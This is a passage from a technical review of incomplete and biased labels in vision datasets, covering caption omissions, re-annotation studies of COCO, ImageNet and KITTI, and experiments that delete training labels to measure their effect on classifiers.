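| Caption words (1,000 words) | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 | – |
| COCO object labels (73 categories) | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 |
| Flickr users' tags (1,000 tags) | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | – |

The mention output is better at predicting captions and the presence output is better at predicting object labels, as expected if the two branches had learned different things. But on object labels they differ by only 0.3 points, so most of the 3.1-point gain there doesn't depend on telling presence from relevance at test time. Misra and colleagues attribute the small difference to lower label noise for large objects in these 73 categories. Extra parameters alone do not explain the gains, because an ordinary classifier with as many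 parameters scored 33.8 on captions. The method closes only about a quarter of the gap to a classifier trained on the object labels.

The Flickr test labels are users' own tags, which have the same sort of gaps as the training labels. The score nearly doubles there, which looks like the most impressive result, but this is evidence that the model predicts tagging better and little evidence that it recognises more of what is in the pictures.

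Misra and colleagues also tested whether omission depends on the image. They trained a version of their model in which a word's relevance probabilities are the same for every picture, which assumes that people leave out bicycles, for example, at one fixed rate. It scored 34.3 on captions, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary classifier and 36.3 for the version in which relevance could vary with the image. Among pictures where the presence output for "fence" was at least 0.8, the mention output varied widely, from low for a fence at a soccer game to high for one between a bear and a person. These probabilities are the model's own estimates, but they describe image-dependent omission, which causes ranking errors.

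### Information that captions rarely contain

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to match each picture with its own caption rather than with captions from other pictures, and later generative models generate text to answer questions about a picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of such text: position, time, number and negation. These omissions come from the same reporting habits as missing labels, though they are not missing labels in the strict sense because captions have no fixed list of categories.

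The predictions about what caption writers leave out come from linguistics, mainly from Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. "A cat and a dog" is a more natural caption than "a cat left of a dog", which makes the position sound important. Few people would add that a thrown ball will come down. Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them, and nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog. Captions therefore don't provide a model with confirmed absences, which Open Images deliberately collects from its annotators.

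Kamath and colleagues estimated how often captions contain such information by searching for words like "left of", "before", "six" and "not" and checking 100 hits of each kind by hand. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, 8.8% of captions contain number words, but only about 1.7% count something in the picture. They also had people write new captions for 100 COCO images under different instructions. The table gives the percentage of captions with each kind of information.

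| Captions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New captions, COCO's instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| New captions, PixMo's instructions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New captions, instructions asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of omission than they look, because they are shares of all captions, including those for pictures with nothing to count. Kamath and colleagues note that few images show more than two of the same object. Misra's comparison doesn't have this problem, because it starts from objects known to be present.

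The last three rows are much better evidence, since the pictures are the same and only the instructions differ. The instructions for PixMo, the caption collection behind the model Molmo, ask for counts and positions. Under them, more captions included counts and positions, but only 1% mentioned time. The share was 2% under COCO's instructions, which tell writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. Asking for counts, positions, negation and time together raised negation to 52% and time to 44%. When 50 captions had to be at least 50 words long, the shares with positions and counts about doubled, but none contained negation or mentioned time.

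Kamath and colleagues then gave models multiple-choice tests on each kind of information. People scored 100% on all four. Versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, scored 26–31% on position, where guessing gives 25%, and 52–59% on time, where guessing gives 50%. On negation they scored 12–13%, about half of what guessing gives. Each negation question has four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", and in three of them the negated property is one the object has. If the word "not" has no effect on the score, those three fit the picture better than the correct answer does. OpenCLIP did best on number, at 43–64% against 11% for guessing, and number is also the kind of information most common in LAION. However, the images in the number test came from LAION, which may have helped.

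Newer models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position and 97% on time, but 65% on negation. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training data, so it is unclear whether fuller captions made the difference. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the remaining gap to humans may not apply to later models.

The title's claim about scale is based on 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion images. More computation did not improve performance on position or time, and it helped only very slightly with negation. Performance on number improved, but so slowly that matching humans would take several orders of magnitude more computation. This fits the theory that more captions from people with the same habits bring a model closer to the same wrong answer. But the trend may not hold for other designs. When LLaVA-1.5, a generative model, grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters,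 its score on position rose from 38% to 62%. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that such trends could break at much larger scales.

They concede that a model may still recognise an object's colour when captions rarely mention it. People seldom write "yellow banana", but "yellow" and "banana" each occur in many other captions, and a colour looks much the same on one object as on another, so a model can learn the two words separately and combine them. The yellow banana is therefore limited evidence about reporting bias. This kind of learning doesn't work for time, because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

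The concession applies less to a classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for "yellow". Assume-negative training labels every banana picture 0 for "yellow" if its caption omits the word. A flexible network may well recognize yellow in other pictures and still learn not to predict it for bananas.

### Other causes of the same errors

Caption writers favour large and central objects, and so does CLIP, but this doesn't establish that one preference caused the other. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025) attributes CLIP's preference for large objects both to its training captions, which often mention large objects earlier, and to the fact that large objects take up more of the patches into which CLIP divides a picture. The second reason would apply even if captions mentioned everything.

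Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found a similar problem with position. They showed models photographs of two household objects and asked them to choose the correct description. One large OpenCLIP model was correct 88% of the time when the smaller object was near the centre and 46% when it was off to the side or underneath. Accuracy dropped in all 17 models they tested. They attribute the drop to pooling, which condenses the image patches into one summary. Before that step, parts of the network still respond to the off-centre object. Drawing red boxes around the objects raised the OpenCLIP model's off-centre accuracy from 46% to 57% without retraining, but it made some other models less accurate.

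This result shows where information is lost, but it doesn't rule out the captions as the cause. CLIP learned to condense pictures by matching them to captions. If the captions mostly described what was in the middle of each picture, CLIP may have learned to discard what was at the edges.

The cause of the negation errors is also disputed. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that they stem from the way models compare images with text, not merely from scarce data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the cause is too few negated sentences in training, a limit of the network's attention mechanism or something else. Kamath and colleagues also give the training method a role, because a count or position in a caption usually follows the main content, and CLIP can match the caption to its picture without it. Fuller captions might therefore change little unless the training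 method changed too.

Their one experiment on training data is small. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 more examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of those examples involved counting, but only to 50.7% when 6.9% did. So counting data helps, and the model's design doesn't rule out improvement. But extra training can improve a skill whatever made it weak, so the result doesn't show that omitted counts caused the original errors.

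The comparison by Misra and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. On COCO, a classifier trained on captions scored 63.7 and one trained on object labels scored 76.3. Several differences between captions and object labels contribute to this 12.6-point gap. Captions omit many objects, omit them unevenly, and use "man", "woman" and "child" where the object labels have only "person". The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the uneven omissions, or whether they caused any particular mistake.

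## Re-annotation studies: how much is missing from object and scene datasets

Misra and colleagues judged captions against COCO's object labels, which also have gaps. To measure such gaps, researchers have people re-annotate a dataset to a stricter standard, then compare the two versions. Two large efforts from 2026 cover the best-known object datasets, but their teams disagree about what a complete set of labels would be.

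### COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets for object detection, the task of naming every object in a picture and drawing a box around it. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday scenes, while KITTI and Cityscapes show streets.

The team divided the job into short questions. An annotator first saw one image and one category, such as "bicycle", and put a dot on everything that might belong to it. Two more annotators saw the image with the dots in place and added any they thought were missing. Next, two people in turn drew or corrected a box for each dot. At least 11 people then picked a category for the box or answered "can't solve". Their answers form a soft label, which gives each category a probability. If 8 of 11 people choose "car" and 3 choose "van", the soft label is 0.73 car and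 0.27 van. The new counts include an object if one category has a probability above 0.5.

| Dataset | Objects in old labels | Objects in new labels | Change | Missed by old labels | Missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation images) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
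| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

For the last two columns, three experts searched 600 images from each dataset (the 500 validation images for Cityscapes) for objects missing from either set of labels.

Much of the growth comes from objects that the original annotators left out on purpose. In COCO, a single box can stand for a whole group, and the new annotators boxed each member separately. Annotations for carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, for apples from 239 to 1,186 and for books from 1,161 to 3,218. The new annotators also labelled everything in KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the original annotators had labelled nothing.

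The two estimates of how many objects were missing from COCO's labels disagree. A 40% increase in labels means the old version lacked at least 29% of the objects in the new one, but the experts estimated that 13.1% were missing. They counted about 7.8 objects per image, whereas the new labels have 10.3, so they probably didn't count every item in a group, such as each carrot in a pile.

These are also counts of objects, but a classifier needs only one yes or no per category for each image. If annotators boxed one carrot and skipped twenty others beside it, the image still has the correct label "carrot". The share of missing image-level labels must therefore be smaller than the growth in boxes suggests.

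Penquitt and colleagues also sorted the differences by type. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A new box counts as missing from the old labels if it overlaps no old box by more than 10%. It counts as misplaced if it matches no old box but overlaps one by 10 to 50%. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose category had a probability of at least 0.8.

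| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong category | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong category, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 | 3,497 | 98 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 | 1,290 | 25 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |

Missing boxes far outnumber wrong categories except in KITTI's strict count, where they are still twice as common. But among large, clear objects, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. The strict counts of missing boxes are lower mainly because they leave out small objects. On COCO, the height limit alone reduces the number from 16,219 to 3,182. The strict count doesn't exclude members of groups, so some of the 2,685 boxes still missing in COCO's strict count may be for people in a crowd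 that already had a box. For KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues also count errors separately outside the "don't care" regions, where only 397 large, clear objects are missing, about 1% of the original number.

The headline figures therefore overstate how often annotators overlooked something obvious. They still give some evidence that omission depends on an object's surroundings, which is what matters for shortcuts. An apple in a full bowl is less likely to have its own box than an apple alone on a table. Re-annotating the Cityscapes validation images raised the number of individually labelled bicycles from 1,175 to 1,872, and the added ones were often in dense scenes, where a group label may have covered them before.

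The new labels have errors too. Annotators saw a proposed category for each box, and people tend to accept proposals. For kitchen objects in COCO, annotators chose the proposed category 90% of the time when they saw it as a proposal and 73% of the time when they didn't, and a statistical correction removed only about half of the difference. The new labels also had no counterpart for 3,057 old COCO boxes. On review, two thirds of these were real objects that the new annotators had missed.

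### ImageNet's validation set

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and named the result ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through related categories together, wrote definitions based on what the images showed, and drew boxes around the objects.

They found that 33.3% of the images show more than one ImageNet category and 3.8% show none. About 12% of the original labels are wrong. That figure seems to include the 1,886 images with no valid category, because adding them to the 2,763 images with a different single label and the 1,387 with several labels but not the original one gives 6,036, or 12.1%.

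Incomplete labels are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 16,666 images with several labels, 15,279 have a correct original label that leaves something out. Adding up the label counts gives at least 32,000 missing labels, compared with 50,000 recorded ones. Not all of the missing labels refer to separate objects, since a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool".

Earlier relabelling projects found fewer images with several labels. Volkov and colleagues list shares of 11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3% and 21.6%, the last from Tsipras and colleagues. They attribute their own higher figure to initially asking annotators to label every object. The projects also covered different images. The 11.0% comes from a set of only 5,440 images, and the 18.3% from 20,000. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.9% for an earlier version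 of the Volkov relabelling. That version covered 625 categories and left out most wild animals, which presumably tend to appear alone in photos.

The projects also often disagree about individual images. In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues compared several earlier projects. More than one project had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but only 33% of the whole validation set had the same labels in every project that reviewed them. Each project interpreted the categories in its own way and had its own rules for hard cases.

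### Overlapping categories and changing images

Part of this comes from how the categories are defined. The dictionary that ImageNet's makers used defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, which also describes many cats in the separate category "tabby". Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images labeled "tiger cat", and it classified 57% as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. They trust the 24% as an estimate of how many of the images show actual tigers. A classifier trained on these labels has to distinguish the tigers labeled "tiger cat" from those labeled "tiger" by whatever else differs between the two sets of pictures.

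An expert also relabelled four categories from the weasel family. In the validation set, 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, as were 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels. Only one of the 50 "black-footed ferret" images (2%) showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues note that ferrets often appear in homes or near people, which may have biased the labelling. A classifier trained on such images could learn to associate indoor backgrounds with the black-footed ferret, a wild species.

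Kisel and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images that each have an exact copy in the training set with a different label. One picture labeled "computer mouse" also appears in the training set, slightly altered, with the label "mousetrap". Removing the exact duplicates from the validation set raised the accuracy of two models by 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points.

The meaning of a label can also shift between training and testing. The training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats, while all 50 validation images show kayaks. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of them when given the category name "canoe" and 100% when given "kayak". For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that ImageNet's makers collected the validation images up to three years after the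 training images, and only from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The canoe validation images need to be relabelled or replaced with photographs of canoes, but relabelling can't fix the planetarium problem, which comes from the choice of images.

### Scene datasets

When ADE20K's expert labelled the same images twice, Zhou and colleagues found that a few images accounted for much of the disagreement between the two rounds. In the median image, 0.3% of the pixels were given a different name and 2.6% belonged to objects labelled in only one round. The average was about 6% for each measure.

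Different people agreed far less. Two outside annotators with experience of image labelling worked on 20 images from ADE20K, and their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the annotator who came closer to the expert, 35.8% of all pixels differed because only one of them had labelled the object, 14.9% because they named it differently and 7.9% because they outlined it differently. The outside annotators marked 16 regions per image on average, while the expert marked 29. Using a single annotator therefore probably made ADE20K more consistent than a larger team would have, but its labels reflect that person's habits.

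*ATLANTIS* (2021), a dataset of scenes with water, shows a similar difference. Three annotators relabelled 52 images, chosen partly because they were hard. They matched the approved labels on 79–84% of pixels overall, but on 90–95% in images they had originally labelled themselves.

Zhou and colleagues describe the object labels of SUN, an older scene database, as noisy, and warn that annotators choose different names for the same object when they can use any word they like. Even their own expert switched between "car" and "truck" for a big car, and between "palm tree" and "tree". Inconsistent names can lead to missing labels. If half the annotators write "palm tree" instead of "tree", assume-negative training gives the "tree" classifier pictures in which an obvious tree is labeled 0.

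In scene collections with one label per image, it is hard to decide where one category ends and another begins. *Places* merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort". For another 53 pairs that workers confused, such as "pond" and "lake", it had workers assign each image to one of the two or to neither. This makes the labels more consistent, but it forces a choice where both may apply, as in a photograph of a field that gradually becomes a forest. In an earlier step, a second round of checking rejected 25.4% of the images that the first round had accepted. This figure measures how often the first workers accepted images too easily, not how many images deserve a second scene label.

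### What would count as complete

Penquitt and colleagues wanted every visible object labelled, even doubtful ones, and used soft labels to record the doubt. Volkov and colleagues started with the same aim but gave it up. When their annotators zoomed in, they found a minivan and its wheels in a picture of a balloon, and a T-shirt and a sock in a picture of a fountain. These objects were only a few dozen pixels across and people could recognise them only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Under the revised rule, annotators label at least everything that a person notices within five seconds. Volkov and colleagues also use one box for five or more objects of the same category in ReImageNet, whereas Penquitt and colleagues wanted a box for each.

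Some of this disagreement arises because the datasets are used for different tasks. An ImageNet classifier predicts one label per picture, so an unlabelled sock affects its score only if it predicts "sock". A detector has to report every object, and any unlabelled object it finds counts as a false alarm.

For training, both rules have drawbacks. If annotators identify a blur as a sock because it is at the end of a leg, the label is correct, but a classifier can fit it only by inferring socks from legs, which teaches it to rely on context. Labelling only what stands out brings back a form of reporting bias, because whether an object stands out depends on what is around it. A bicycle may stand out in a kitchen but not in a crowded street. Treating the tiny objects as unknown, as LVIS does with categories that nobody checked, would avoid teaching a classifier that they are either present or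 absent.

Annotators also disagree about which objects are present when they work from the same list. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators labelled the same 186 frames of kitchen video from a list of 1,422 possible objects. All five marked 940 of them, none marked 295, and they disagreed about the other 187, or 13%. In 97 of those cases a single annotator left the object out, which looks like an oversight. In 38 cases only one annotator marked it.

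Annotation time also limits completeness. In the study by Penquitt and colleagues, an annotator took 2.5 seconds on average to check one COCO image for one category. Checking COCO's 118,000 training images for 80 categories three times over would take almost 20,000 hours, not counting the time to draw boxes, and the project had 5,000 hours for all four datasets. ReImageNet also covers only validation images, so the training labels of both COCO and ImageNet remain unchanged.

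### Objects without their surroundings

Volkov and colleagues used ReImageNet's boxes to test how well models recognise objects without the surrounding scene, making one tight crop for each of the 96,051 boxes. EVA-02, a supervised model (one trained on ImageNet's labels), was correct on 91.4% of the full images and 58.0% of the crops. Gemma 4, a language model that accepts images, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the scene is removed.

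Besides removing context, cropping leaves objects with little detail, because the average crop covers a third of the picture and many are far smaller. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised models do badly because they learned from full images, not small, tight crops. The scoring also became stricter. On a full image with a bicycle and a sock, either answer counts as correct, but on the crops a model has to get both right. When Volkov and colleagues counted an image as correct if the model recognised at least one of its crops, EVA-02 scored 92.2%, slightly more than on full images.

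Two other versions of the test reduce some of these problems. The first uses only the largest box from each image, and EVA-02 scored 80.6% on it. For the second, Volkov and colleagues expanded each crop as far as possible without touching another box, and left out boxes that already overlapped. These crops cover 82% of the picture on average and contain one annotated object each. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on them and Gemma 4 scored 65.8%. The expanded crops keep much of the background but remove the other labelled objects, so EVA-02's remaining drop of 13.6 points could partly reflect a reliance on companion objects. The stricter scoring and the different selection of objects could also contribute. A cleaner test would keep each object at the same size and position and replace only its surroundings.

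Context is sometimes legitimate evidence for a label rather than a shortcut. Volkov and colleagues show two pictures of white cream on skin, one with a festival in the background and the other with a beach. People label the first "face paint" and the second "sunscreen" solely because of the background.

### Benchmarks built from ImageNet

Many other test sets reuse ImageNet's images or categories. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues examined images on which two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answer conflicted with the corrected labels in 4.74% of these images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection made by nearly the same procedure, it conflicted with the benchmark's own labels in 11.15% of 6,801 such images. If the models are jointly wrong equally often on both sets,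 wrong labels account for the extra 6.4 points, or 436 images.

Across six such benchmarks, the rate of conflict was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on ImageNet. On CounterAnimal, built to test robustness to spurious features, the rate was 4.76%, compared with 1.95% on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but that depends on their assumption about how often two models make the same mistake. The assumption is reasonable for ImageNet-V2 but doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. ReImageNet's results show that every model does worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label images in general, so two models may well make more of the same mistakes there.

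### Scores, rankings and hidden errors

Adding missing objects to a test set can raise or lower a detector's score. An unlabelled bicycle that the detector found changes from a false alarm to a correct answer once it is labelled, while one that the detector overlooked becomes a miss. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on both versions of their datasets and measured mAP, averaged over several standards for how closely a box must fit. Three detectors (RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) had been trained on each dataset's old labels. The other three find whatever a text prompt names and had not been trained on KITTI's labels.

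| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

All scores fell on COCO, mostly because of small objects. Grounding DINO's score fell from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects and hardly changed on large ones. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO, where two pairs of adjacent models swapped places. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first.

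Detectors trained on KITTI's old labels seemed far better than Grounding DINO until the test labels changed, and retraining them on the new labels reversed the pattern. Gaps shared by the old training and test labels could explain part of this result, but not all of it, because RT-DETR's score also fell from 80.2 to 44.4 on large objects, few of which were missing. The old and new labels probably also differ in how annotators placed boxes or separated categories. On small objects, where most of the omissions are, RT-DETR's score fell much further, from 76.2 to 13.2, as one would expect if it had also learned which objects KITTI's annotators skipped.

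ImageNet shows a milder version of this. With the corrected labels, and any correct label accepted, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% while EVA-02 stayed at 91.4%, narrowing EVA-02's lead by about a quarter. On images with a single corrected label that differs from the original, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 35.6%. In the 625-category version, Kisel and colleagues ranked EVA-02 first of 13 models overall and twelfth on such images. This suggests that classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels reproduce some of its labelling errors. This evidence is imperfect because annotators saw suggestions from other models while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards what such models predict.

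The earlier example of bicycles in streets and kitchens shows how a test set can hide a shortcut. Bicycles are present in 40 of 100 doubtful street pictures and 90 of 100 clear kitchen pictures. If the test annotators have the same uneven habits as the training annotators, they label bicycles in 36 of the street pictures but only 27 of the kitchen pictures. A classifier that wrongly ranks the street pictures higher then scores better than one that ranks them correctly. Re-annotation exposes the mistake only if the new annotators look as carefully in kitchens as in streets.

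## Experiments that remove labels and compare the resulting classifiers

Re-annotation can measure how many labels are missing from a dataset, but it rarely shows what a classifier learned from their absence, because nobody knows exactly how the original annotators decided what to leave out. Researchers therefore take a dataset with nearly complete labels, usually COCO, and delete some of the training labels by a known rule. They train one classifier on the remaining labels and another on the full set, then test both on complete labels. Any labels COCO already lacked are missing from both training sets, so their absence should affect the two classifiers in similar ways.

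### One label per image

Cole and colleagues introduced the single-positive version of this experiment in 2021. For each training image, they kept one of the recorded categories at random and removed the rest. They did this once per dataset, so each image has the same label throughout training.

Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that had already learned from ImageNet. They either froze it and trained only a new final layer, or trained the whole network. The mAP on COCO was as follows:

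| Labels used in training | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| One positive and all true absences | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| One positive, all blanks treated as absent | 62.3 | 64.1 |

The middle row is an artificial case in which the loss skips the deleted labels but still uses every true absence. It separates the effect of having fewer positive labels from the effect of false negatives. When only the final layer was trained, having fewer positive labels lowered the score by 3.0 points, and false negatives lowered it by another 4.7. When the whole network was trained, the drops were 5.3 and 6.4 points. Cole and colleagues suggest that false negatives do more damage when they can also corrupt the earlier layers, though the drop from having fewer positives grew too.

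A small share of false negatives is enough to do this. COCO's training images have 2.9 recorded categories on average, so keeping one label per image leaves about 1.9 present categories among the 79 blanks, and only about 2.5% of the zeros are wrong. This is also why ignoring blanks can work worse than treating them as absences, even though it seems more careful. When Cole and colleagues gave the classifier one confirmed absence per image and ignored all other blanks, it scored 60.8 with only the final layer trained and 59.7 with the whole network trained, below assume-negative training in both cases.

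When one label per picture is kept at random, each category present has a labelling propensity of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of categories in the picture. The propensity is therefore not constant, which would be the harmless case in the theory. A bicycle always keeps its label if it is the only category, but only one time in five if there are four others. With unlimited data, assume-negative training would lower the score of every category in a crowded picture. A clear bicycle ($f = 0.9$) would score 0.9 alone and 0.18 with four other categories.

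In *Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) varied how many labels they deleted. An image with $n$ labels kept $\lfloor n(1-r) \rfloor + 1$ of them, chosen at random, where $r$ controls the share deleted. An image with only one label therefore always kept it. Training that treated missing labels as negatives scored 80.3 on COCO with all labels, 76.8 with 75% of them, 70.5 with 40%, and 68.6 with one label per image (34%).

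Averaged over categories, F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, fell from 74.9 with all labels to 43.8 with one label per image. It fell much more than mAP, as expected if omitting labels lowers the scores more than it changes their order.

*Incomplete Multi-Label Image Recognition by Co-learning Semantic-Aware Features and Label Recovery* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a more even deletion rule, hiding a fixed share of all labels at random, absences as well as presences. It lists COCO results for a loss that skips the hidden labels: 78.5 with 90% of the labels known, 77.2 with 50% and 61.6 with 10%. So half of COCO's labels are nearly enough if training treats blanks as unknown. This doesn't test assume-negative training under a constant propensity, because the skipped blanks never become false negatives. A direct test would delete every positive label with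 the same probability, even when it is the only one on an image, and put a 0 in each blank.

### Rules that imitate annotators

Cole and colleagues called random choice an oversimplification, since real annotators may prefer large objects or familiar categories. Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023), in *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, therefore compared it with three rules based on studies of what people mention. Each rule gives the probability that category $i$ keeps its label in an image where it is present:

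$$P_{\text{uniform}}(i) = \frac{1}{n} \qquad P_{\text{size}}(i) = \frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}$$

$$P_{\text{location}}(i) = \frac{1/D_i}{\sum_j 1/D_j} \qquad P_{\text{semantic}}(i) = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The sums run over the categories present. $A_i$ is the total area of the boxes for category $i$, and $D_i$ is their average distance from the centre of the image. $m_i$ is how often people marked the category correctly when COCO's makers had them point out objects in a separate exercise.

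If a bicycle covers 10% of a picture, an oven 30% and a person 60%, the bicycle keeps its label with probability 0.1 under the size rule. If the only other object is a cup that covers 2%, the probability is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. The bicycle looks the same in both pictures, but it is about eight times as likely to keep its label in the second.

Arroyo and colleagues made three sets of labels for each new rule and trained only the final layer. They took the results for the uniform rule from earlier papers. The table gives mAP on COCO for assume-negative training and three alternatives. ROLE, from Cole and colleagues, estimates the missing labels during training. Entropy maximisation, from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), pushes the outputs for those labels towards uncertainty instead of 0.

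| Training method | Uniform | Size | Location | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-negative | 62.3 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Assume-negative with label smoothing | 64.8 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| ROLE | 66.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Entropy maximisation | 70.7 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.6 |

Choosing labels by size rather than uniformly lowers the score by an average of 7.3 points across the four methods, and choosing them by location lowers it by 1.4. These averages are probably a little too high. The 70.7 for entropy maximisation is higher than the 70.0 that Cole and colleagues got from a final layer trained on complete labels, so it most likely comes from training the whole network. Without entropy maximisation, the averages are 6.5 and 1.1.

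Every rule leaves one label per image, so the columns differ only in which labels are missing. The drop under the size rule is therefore good evidence that the pattern of omission matters, but weaker evidence that context matters. A fork is rarely the largest object in an image, so the size rule leaves few positive examples of forks, and mAP gives forks the same weight as people. This shortage may account for some of the 5.3 points that assume-negative training lost. A useful control would delete as many fork labels as the size rule does, but from randomly chosen images.

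The semantic rule has a similar problem. Arroyo and colleagues did not divide the total count $m_i$ by the number of pictures containing the category, so a common category gets a high value partly because it is common.

The paper concludes that the uniform benchmark ranks training methods in about the same order as the other rules do, but overestimates how well the methods would perform in practice. The rankings agree only roughly. Label smoothing helps under the uniform rule but slightly hurts under the size rule, and ROLE beats entropy maximisation only under the semantic rule.

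*One Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) considers a stricter rule, under which annotators always record the most salient category, the one that stands out most. It argues that labels chosen this way are harder to learn from than labels chosen at random, because the missing labels tend to belong to things that are harder to recognise. In *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried three proxies for salience: the area an object covers, a trained classifier's confidence, and how well CLIP matches the category to the picture. The table gives mAP for ordinary cross-entropy training and for their method, CoST.

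| Label kept | COCO, ordinary | COCO, CoST | Pascal VOC, ordinary | Pascal VOC, CoST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 79.2 | – | 91.7 | – |
| Highest CLIP score | 62.7 | 70.8 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| Highest confidence | 56.3 | 69.8 | 83.2 | 90.4 |
| Largest area | 46.1 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 87.1 |

Ordinary training loses 33 points on COCO when only the largest category in each image keeps its label. Under Arroyo's size rule, a small object sometimes keeps its label, but here it never does if anything larger is present. Its propensity is then exactly 0, and no weighting of the recorded labels can correct for that. A method can still generalise from labelled examples, such as cups that were the largest object in their image, to cups that weren't.

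Jin and colleagues compared the network's features for recorded and hidden examples of each category and found that the two groups generally differed more than random groups of the same sizes. CoST therefore keeps two average feature vectors per category, one from recorded examples and one from likely hidden ones. The classifier from the previous round of training proposes the likely hidden examples, and CLIP checks them. A blank whose features resemble the hidden average more than the recorded one can get a higher target. With the largest-area rule, CoST closes 83% of the gap to complete labels on Pascal VOC, where most images have only one or two categories, but 37% on COCO.

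The confidence rule compares categories within a picture, so the other objects present again affect the propensity. For example, a perfectly clear cup loses its label when the person holding it is clearer still. The rule may therefore not be harmless, even though omitting the more doubtful objects mostly keeps images in the right order.

### Losses designed for missing labels

Many methods for handling incomplete annotation change only the loss. Cole and colleagues tried reducing the weight of the zeros that stand in for missing labels, so that all the zeros in an image together count as much as its one recorded label. Label smoothing replaces the targets 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95, so that no label is treated as certain.

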